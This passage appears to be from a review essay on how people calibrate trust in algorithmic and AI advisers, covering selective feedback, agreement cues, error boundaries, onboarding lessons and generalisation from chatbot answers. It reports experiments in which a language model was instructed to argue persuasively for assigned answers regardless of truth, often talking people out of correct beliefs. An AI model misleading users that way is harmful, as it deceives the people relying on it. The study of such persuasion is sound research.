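The formulas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's appendix show when each mistake can happen. With the accuracies above, users will hesitate forever about a better machine if fewer than about 33% of cases call for action. They may settle on a worse machine if more than about 65% do. Between those figures, they will eventually learn whether the machine is better or worse.

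### Are the missing results really to blame?

The doctor could learn which machine she has without doing any more biopsies, because the unverified cases are also evidence. The better machine would recommend a biopsy for 18% of her patients and the worse one for 34%. A doctor who noticed how rarely her machine recommended biopsies would have good reason to think it was the better one. Each recommendation against a biopsy should multiply the odds that she has the better machine by 82/66, or about 1.24.

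This evidence is enough to reverse her conclusion. If she follows the better machine and counts only biopsies, ten typical patients will roughly halve the odds that it is the better kind. If she also counts its recommendations against biopsies, the same ten patients will nearly triple the odds. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a user who takes full account of the unverified cases will always eventually learn the truth, as will a user who sees every outcome. Taking partial account of them can also be enough; in the biopsy example, their formula implies that the doctor needs to give unverified cases at least about 43% of the weight they deserve.

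So the mistake comes from combining selective feedback with a habit of ignoring whatever lacks feedback. But the habit would be hard to break in practice. Unlike the doctor in the model, a real doctor doesn't know how common cancer is among her patients or exactly how accurate each kind of machine would be. She may not be able to tell whether a machine that recommends few biopsies is avoiding false alarms or missing cancers.

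The model also explains why people might overrule algorithms even if they aren't prejudiced against them. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, emphasised this in its announcement of the results. The doctor in the example regularly overrules a machine that performs better than she does, even though she has nothing against machines.

Prejudice against the machine can make things worse, though not always. In one extension of the model, users give the machine's mistakes more weight than they should. If the doctor counts each mistake as slightly more than two, she will stop hesitating and reject the better machine for good. But the same extra weight would keep the surgeon from settling on the worse machine.

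These are theorems about an idealised user, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. They also fit some jobs better than others. A lender may never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, whereas a cancer that a doctor misses will usually become apparent later, so the feedback is delayed rather than absent.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues studied what people learn about a conversational adviser without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The researchers had chosen difficult questions. Students in an earlier test got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

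Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was a large language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched.

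The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the student had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The test was also harder. The final question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

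| Final question | Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Followed the adviser, with feedback | Followed the adviser, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right (experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

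With feedback, people were much more likely to follow an adviser that had always been right than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed the unhelpful adviser more often than the helpful one, but that comparison included only 97 people and the difference could easily be due to chance.

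Those participants had started with the right answer and an average confidence of about 95%, but 67% of them abandoned that answer after talking to an adviser with a perfect record. Feedback had taught them that the adviser was usually right, but it didn't help them the one time the adviser was wrong. People who had talked to the same helpful adviser without feedback were less likely to be misled.

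People trusted the adviser from the start, so feedback seems to have worked mainly by reducing trust in bad advisers. In a fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the language model in their first conversation switched to its answer before they knew anything about its record.

### Hints and human advisers

People might learn about a conversational adviser by getting to know it, or they might only learn how well its answers predict the right ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave some participants in the third experiment a one-line message that stated an answer, without any argument or conversation. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations. On the final question, 17% of people followed a hint, while 42% followed an adviser after a conversation.

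With feedback, 25% of people followed hints from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The benefit of a good record did not differ significantly between hints and conversations, though a secondary measure, based on changes in confidence, suggested that it was somewhat larger in conversations. So people may mostly have been learning how reliable the source was, and the conversation made it more persuasive whatever its record.

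The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. On the final question, 90% of people followed a language model that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

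People may still judge humans and machines by the same standards. The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't believe or understand, and even when their assigned answer was right, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement. One claimed that the helium in a balloon lets it defy gravity. Listeners therefore had good reason to give these advisers less credit for being right. Because everyone received feedback, the experiment also can't show whether people are any better at judging a human adviser without feedback.

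### What the conversations left out

Participants had little time to form an opinion of the adviser. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so people had spent about five minutes with the adviser before the test. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more opportunities to catch it contradicting itself. On the difficult questions, participants also had little knowledge to check the adviser's answers against.

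Still, participants didn't use some of the evidence they had. In the third experiment, when people without feedback disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Although they resisted about half of the false arguments, they didn't become warier of the adviser later.

A longer experiment also found no sign of learning. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the chance that each person was over 21. After each estimate, participants saw an AI's judgment that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answer. They then moved on to the next face without learning the person's age.

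Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards, counting an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so always following it would have raised their accuracy by another 10.1 percentage points, more than twice the 4.4 points they gained. Neither their accuracy nor the way they responded to the AI changed significantly over the 160 rounds.

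The flat average could hide some people who came to trust the AI more and others who came to trust it less. The study also had no comparison group with feedback, which matters because the experiments with what-if planning tools showed that feedback doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. But the result suggests that having too few conversations, just five, was not the only problem in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

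### Judging an algorithm by whether it agrees

Users who never learn the outcome can still compare the advice with their own opinion. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people treat agreement with a model as a sign of its accuracy. They asked online workers to predict, before and after seeing a model's prediction, whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partners again.

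For each of the first 20 cases, people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had given the same answer. The model agreed with this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the participant's group. Participants never learned whether they or the model were right. Over the next ten cases, how much they relied on the model depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them.

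This is sensible if people are usually right when they feel confident. For a yes/no question, suppose the user is right with probability *u* and the algorithm with probability *a*, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree with probability:

*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)

The table shows how often users of different ability would agree with a good algorithm and with a poor one.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an algorithm that is 90% accurate | Agreement with an algorithm that is 60% accurate |
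|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

A user who is right 90% of the time could reliably tell the two algorithms apart after about 30 cases, but one who is right 60% of the time would need about 540. Agreement is uninformative for a user who is only guessing, and a user who is wrong more often than right will agree more with the worse algorithm. Confidence doesn't prevent this, since Lu and Yin's pilot participants felt confident about some cases that most of them got wrong.

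Agreement is also misleading when the user and the algorithm make the same mistakes. Suppose a manager is right about 70% of job applicants, and a company trains an algorithm on her past decisions until it copies her perfectly. It will agree with her every time and be right 70% of the time. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of hers, will agree with her on only 66% of applicants. If she judges by agreement, she will choose the copy, which can't correct any of her mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could compensate for them.

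Experts can also misjudge how much an AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what the radiologists already knew. When a radiologist and an AI have examined the same X-ray, their agreement should be less reassuring than if each had separate evidence.

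### Do people always rely on agreement?

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less sign of this habit. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years, in two rounds of 15 cases. In the first round, the researchers set the algorithm to match each participant's initial prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The number of matches had almost no effect on how often participants' answers agreed with the algorithm's in the second round.

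The two experiments can be reconciled because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt confident, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases that people found difficult. Participants predicted only 45% of the difficult cases correctly, compared with 73% of the easy ones. At 45% accuracy, people could learn almost nothing about the algorithm from whether it agreed with them, so they were right to disregard agreement. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave participants another basis for judging it.

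Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that people consider how confident they were in their own judgments when deciding how much to rely on a model. When people disagreed with the model on cases they felt confident about, they relied on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt confident about. The disagreement had no effect on their reliance if they had mostly agreed with the model on cases they were unsure about.

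The photograph experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people use their confident judgments to test the AI, because a flat contradiction should then have made them doubt it. When the AI disagreed with people who were almost certain that somebody was under 21, they raised their average estimate of the chance that the person was older from 2.5% to 31.8%. People with less extreme opinions moved only about 8 points when it contradicted them. Kovach and colleagues looked for doubts about the AI after people had largely rejected a recommendation that contradicted a strong opinion. Participants seemed to move slightly less on the next face, but the effect almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

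### Practice on cases with known answers

An organisation that can't give users results as they work could let them practise first on old cases with known answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, the first four conversations served as this kind of practice, and learning four answers made people much more wary of the bad adviser. But that adviser was always wrong, which made it unusually easy to spot. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 33 cases to tell a machine that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, and many more to detect a smaller difference.

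In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, half of the participants learned the outcomes of the first 15 cases, and nobody learned outcomes after that. More agreement with the algorithm made people more confident in their predictions, but only if they had not seen outcomes. Practice with known outcomes may therefore keep people from feeling surer just because an algorithm agrees with them. Since the algorithm was about equally accurate in every group, the experiment can't show whether practice helps people tell good algorithms from bad ones.

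The organisation also has to choose the practice cases carefully. A hospital would need to include patients who had no biopsy and whose later health is known. It might use only old biopsies because it knows their results, but those patients had biopsies because somebody suspected cancer. The practice set would then leave out most of the healthy patients whom a good machine correctly spares from a biopsy.

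### Occasional checks

Another option is to measure the algorithm's accuracy from time to time and tell users the result. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants were told once, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, their reliance depended mostly on this figure. How often the model had agreed with them, a misleading clue to its accuracy, no longer mattered much.

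Kovach and colleagues had less success with a similar figure. They told roughly half of their participants at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it recognised people over and under 21. These participants responded to the AI's advice in much the same way as the others and were no more accurate.

One possible reason is that the figure wasn't very surprising. At the end, people who had never seen it guessed, on average, that the AI was right 67% of the time, and people who had seen it remembered 68%. In Lu and Yin's experiment, by contrast, a score of 50% on a yes/no task meant that the model had done no better than chance. That score also covered cases that participants had just judged themselves, which may have made it more convincing. No experiment has separated these explanations.

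Checks would help with selective feedback only if they included decisions that users normally can't verify and were kept separate from everyday experience. Suppose the doctor in the biopsy example follows the better machine and arranges for some of the patients who had no biopsy to be monitored until it is clear whether they are ill. If she adds these cases to her existing tally, she will have to monitor about 40% of the patients who had no biopsy before her trust stops falling, because false alarms from her biopsies are still overrepresented. If she instead judges the machine only on a random sample of all her patients, about 33 will usually be enough.

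A lender could do something similar by approving a small random sample of the applicants its algorithm would reject. Defaults would cost money, but the lender would learn whether people it normally turns away repay their loans. The argument for such checks relies on de Véricourt and Gurkan's proof that users who see every outcome learn the truth. Experiments have not yet tested whether real users would draw the right conclusion from a sample.

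## Can users learn which cases an algorithm gets wrong?

A doctor who checks a random sample of an algorithm's predictions can learn how often it is right, but not when to overrule it. Suppose an algorithm predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital, and it makes mistakes only on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knew this could use her own judgment for those patients and follow the algorithm for everyone else.

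Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the rule that separates an algorithm's correct answers from its mistakes. Users have to guess this boundary from the cases they see, and they may guess too broadly or too narrowly. If a program errs on young patients with low blood pressure, for example, users may distrust it for all young patients, or only for young women with low blood pressure.

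Bansal and colleagues expected a boundary to be harder to learn if it has several parts, if it has exceptions, or if each case has many features that might matter. The hospital program's boundary has one part and no exceptions. It would have a second part if the program also failed for old patients with high blood pressure, and it would have exceptions if the program got one in ten young patients right. Mistakes that follow a strict rule can still look random to users if the rule depends on information they don't have.

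### Learning to distrust small circles

To test these ideas, the researchers had online workers play a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective, and the objects varied in shape, colour and size. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button to compute the answer, for no gain or loss. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Whether an object counted as defective was random, so workers could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves.

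In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue circles. After several more losses she began to overrule it on small blue circles too, then made a mistake on another red one. She seemed to realise only after that mistake that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

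On average, workers got closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. They earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features, probably because there were more boundaries to consider. If objects have three features with two possible values each, there are 12 boundaries that combine two features, such as "small and circular". With ten features, there are 180. If the boundary has two such parts, there are 66 possibilities with three features and 16,110 with ten.

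Exceptions to the boundary also made learning harder. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it, and workers still improved. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the boundary and 15% of the time outside it. Workers hardly improved at all, and only about half of them chose the best action in a typical round.

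Most real algorithms make some mistakes everywhere, so the version that workers failed to learn is probably the most realistic. But it gave them little reason to learn. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would have earned an average of 1 cent for each recommendation accepted outside it, compared with 4 cents if Marvin had made no mistakes there. Each version began with only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those excluded may have tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

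### When a better algorithm makes a worse team

A software update can change which cases an algorithm gets wrong, so what users have learned about its errors may no longer apply. Another 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues found that an update can harm the joint performance of the user and the algorithm even if it makes the algorithm more accurate.

For example, suppose that in the assembly-line game 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and Marvin gets only those wrong. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. The company then updates Marvin so that it makes only ten mistakes.

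| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Objects it gets wrong | Earnings if the worker keeps the old rule | Earnings after learning the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20 small circles | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Update with new mistakes | 90% | 10 large red squares | $1.20 | $3.60 |
| Update without new mistakes | 90% | 10 small red circles | $3.20 | $3.60 |

With the first update, the worker keeps overruling Marvin about small circles, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts ten bad recommendations about large red squares. This costs the worker $2.00 per 100 objects compared with the old version. Once the worker has learned which objects Marvin now gets wrong, the update earns them only 40 cents more per 100 objects than the old version, so it takes 500 objects to recover the loss from the first 100. The second update is just as accurate, but a worker who doesn't notice it loses no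 money.

In the game, a sudden loss of 16 cents would alert the worker, but a doctor who seldom learns whether the advice was right could keep using the old rule for years.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers check what share of the cases the old version got right the new version also gets right. In the example, this share is 87.5% for the first update and 100% for the second. Developers can also penalise new mistakes when they train the algorithm. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that a slightly less accurate algorithm may be the better choice if people can more easily learn where it fails.

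### Drilling for oil with a poor adviser

People may find it easier to learn how good an aid is overall than where it fails. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) tested over 400 people with an oil-drilling game. On each of three maps, players drilled in 25 of 1,024 squares and saw straight away how much oil they had found. The game subtracted an environmental penalty from the score for drilling in forest, but not in desert. Most players had an aid that recommended where to drill next. The researchers made some versions less accurate by moving the recommendations a random distance.

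| Accuracy of the aid | Median score per drill if the aid played alone | Median score per drill for people with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 70 |
| Medium | 48 | 75 |
| High | 74 | 77 |

After the first drill, people with the least accurate aid drilled about as far from its recommendations as if they had chosen squares at random, while people with better aids drilled closer to them. Yet in a survey afterwards, median acceptance of the aid differed between groups by less than 5 points on a 40-point scale. Solans and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their behaviour to the aid's accuracy more than they adjusted their stated opinions.

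Measuring reliance by how close players drill to the recommended site can overstate how much they rely on an accurate aid, because successful players who ignored the aid would still drill near the oil-rich places it recommended.

Some players had an aid that ignored the cost of drilling in forest, and the researchers told them so. This bias had little effect on scores. When the cost was low, players scored about 75 points per drill with an unbiased aid and 74 with a biased one. When the cost was high, they scored 74 and 71, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's discussion reverses the direction of this difference.) Players may have coped well because the bias had a very simple error boundary. The aid overvalued only forest squares, which players could see on the map.

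### Choosing examples that teach

Most algorithms don't fail in such a visible place, and users who learn from experience have to wait for informative cases to come up. Someone with a record of the algorithm's mistakes could choose better examples for these users.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, base their method on a simple theory of learning. When a new case is similar enough to an example they have studied, people do what would have been right for that example. Otherwise they follow their old habits. A program uses this theory to choose the examples:

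1. For every case in a set with known answers, it works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.
2. It considers each case as a possible example, together with how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. It then predicts how well the person would do after learning that lesson.
3. It keeps the example that would help most, then searches for the best one to add next.

The researchers proved that this step-by-step search achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of examples would bring. The proof assumes that people learn as the theory describes and never apply a lesson to cases where it is wrong.

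For each teaching example, the researchers first ask the person to answer it. They then reveal the right answer, the AI's answer and which of the two to rely on. Next, they show two similar cases that call for opposite choices, along with words typical of the cases the lesson covers. Finally, the person writes down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about football".

In one experiment, 150 people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They could answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right about some of the 11 topics and always wrong about the others. One group studied nine examples chosen by the new method before answering 15 test questions. Another group had no teaching. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well the words matched those in the right answer.

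Overall, the two groups scored about the same on average, 58.2 with teaching and 57.6 without it. But the untaught group had an advantage, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. When people chose to answer themselves, the taught group scored 67.6 and the untaught group 57.6. When they let the AI answer, the taught group scored lower, at 50.7 compared with 57.8.

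Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote down the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing. One such rule was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with the right lessons scored about 9 points higher than the rest of their group, but this doesn't prove that the lessons helped, because careful people would probably write better lessons and also give better answers. The right lessons didn't ensure good choices either. When these 25 people let the AI answer, they scored only 53.4, although they should have been able to pick topics on which it was always right.

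A third group studied 18 examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting cases or typical words. Only 14 of its 50 members wrote the right lessons, so choosing and presenting examples well seems to help people see the pattern.

### Describing the weak spots in words

Since half of the taught group couldn't work out the lessons for themselves, an obvious improvement was to write the lessons for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to do this automatically:

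1. The researchers collect people's answers without the AI, and record when people choose to rely on it if they can.
2. A program represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists.
3. It searches for a group of similar cases where people would gain most by relying on the AI more, or less, than they normally do. The group must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases should call for the same choice.
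4. A language model receives descriptions of 15 cases from the group and five from outside it, and writes a summary of what sets the group apart.
5. The program looks for the outside case that best fits the summary and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model then revises the summary to take account of both, and the program repeats this step.

For example, one group consisted of pictures of motorways at night with no cars. The first summary did not mention that there were no cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The program then found a picture of a busy city street at night that fitted the summary well, and the revised summary described the roads in the group as uncongested.

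People learned each lesson by answering one case from the group and finding out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the summary, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on similar cases. At the end, they repeated any lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. Some people got the lessons, some got recommendations during the test to use or ignore the AI in each case, and some got both. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

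| | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy in the traffic-light task but not in the academic task. The recommendations did not significantly help in either task, and there is weak evidence that they may have done harm in the academic one.

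Even the positive result leaves some doubt about why the lessons worked. Another group in the traffic-light task practised on examples chosen by an older method and received feedback but no written summaries. Their accuracy was 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone didn't cause the improvement. But the 2.2-point difference between this group and the group with full lessons could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the written summaries helped.

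For the academic questions, Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people. Its explanations also often showed that it was unsure, for instance by stating that a question lacked information. When an algorithm is much better than its users, learning where it is weak is also likely to bring little benefit, because this helps only if they can do better there themselves or find somebody who can.

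Developers can also write such lessons from their own tests. Cabrera, Perer and Hong call these lessons "behavior descriptions" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) and define them as details of how an AI performs on subgroups of cases. Relying on developers' tests would take fewer resources than searching for weak spots automatically, but it would miss any weakness the developers hadn't thought to test for.

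### Warning people about a fragile model

A general warning about an algorithm's limitations requires even less work. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of possibly cancerous skin marks. For each picture, the AI gave a melanoma score, a reliability score for its prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

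Beforehand, one group saw no examples. Three other groups saw two examples in which the AI was confident, two in which it was unsure, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

It made no significant difference whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst. There is also no good evidence that the warning itself raised or lowered trust in the AI's individual predictions. People who received the warning and saw examples gave an average trust rating of about 73 out of 100, which was not significantly different from the average of about 71 among people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. People who saw neither examples nor the warning trusted the predictions less, with an average rating of about 67, but the examples could account for that difference.

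That isn't very surprising, because the warning didn't describe an error boundary. Participants learned that small changes to a picture could mislead the AI, but not how to recognise when this had happened.

Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the examples and warnings they received beforehand, mainly because the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration and the examples and warnings explained only another 3%.

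But their measure of calibration is the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. If everyone rated their trust at 70% and the AI was right about 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the gap would be 0 for the first set and 20 points for the second, even though nobody noticed a difference. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which is a better indication of how much people noticed.

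### Guessing the next answer from the last one

No matter how users learn about an algorithm, they see only a few of the cases it could face and have to guess how it will do on the rest. The worker who lost money on a small red circle had to decide whether the lesson applied to red things, small things or circles. A chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject, so its users could generalize from a mistake in many more ways.

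In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use what a language model got right or wrong to judge where else it would succeed. They collected about 19,000 examples of these judgements, covering 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. People generalised in consistent ways that a computer program could learn to predict.

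People's guesses did not always match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose a weak model makes a poor impression, so its user trusts it with only the 20 safest questions out of 100. A strong model makes a good impression, so its user trusts it with 60, including riskier ones.

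| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 20 | 60 |
| Right answers | 19 | 51 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 9 |
| Net value if a mistake costs as much as a right answer gains | 18 | 42 |
| Net value if a mistake costs ten times as much | 9 | −39 |

The strong model could answer the first user's 20 questions at least as well as the weak one. It does more harm only because people who see it succeed go on to use it for questions it can't reliably answer. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, so GPT-4's results can't show how large the problem is today. Other evidence is also scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI error.

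### What a hard question proves

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. This is a reasonable way to judge another person's ability, since an accountant who can answer a difficult question about tax law can almost certainly add up an invoice.

Suppose Omar wants a chatbot to do both jobs. He thinks every chatbot is either good or poor, and that his is equally likely to be either. He expects a good one to get 80% of tax questions and 99% of invoices right, and a poor one to get 10% and 70% right. His chatbot actually gets 80% of tax questions and 85% of invoices right, a combination he hasn't considered. The table shows how a single test would change his expectations if he followed Bayes' rule.

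| What Omar has seen | Expected accuracy on tax questions | Expected accuracy on invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 45% | 85% |
| One tax question answered correctly | 72% | 96% |
| One invoice added up wrongly | 12% | 71% |
| The chatbot's true accuracy | 80% | 85% |

Before testing the chatbot, Omar happened to have an accurate idea of how often it gets invoices wrong, which is about one time in seven. Seeing it answer a tax question brings his opinion of its tax advice closer to the truth, but also convinces him that it hardly ever makes a mistake with invoices, so he may stop checking them. If he had started with an invoice and seen a mistake, he would probably have given up on its tax advice, which is much better than he would then believe.

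Omar's arithmetic is correct in both cases. His mistake is assuming that a chatbot that answers tax questions well can also add up invoices, as an accountant could. Testing it on more tax questions won't correct this, because ten good answers would only make him more confident in its addition.

This is a particular danger with probing, because users choose their own tests and a hard question seems the most efficient one, since a chatbot that can answer it seems sure to handle easy ones. The students who saved an aid for the hardest displays of moving dots didn't need to worry about this, because the researchers had told them it was equally accurate on easy and hard displays. Omar has to find out for himself by testing the chatbot on the kind of invoices he plans to give it. One success would be very weak evidence. To be 95% sure that it gets at least 95% of them right, he would need to see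 it process about 59 typical invoices without a mistake.
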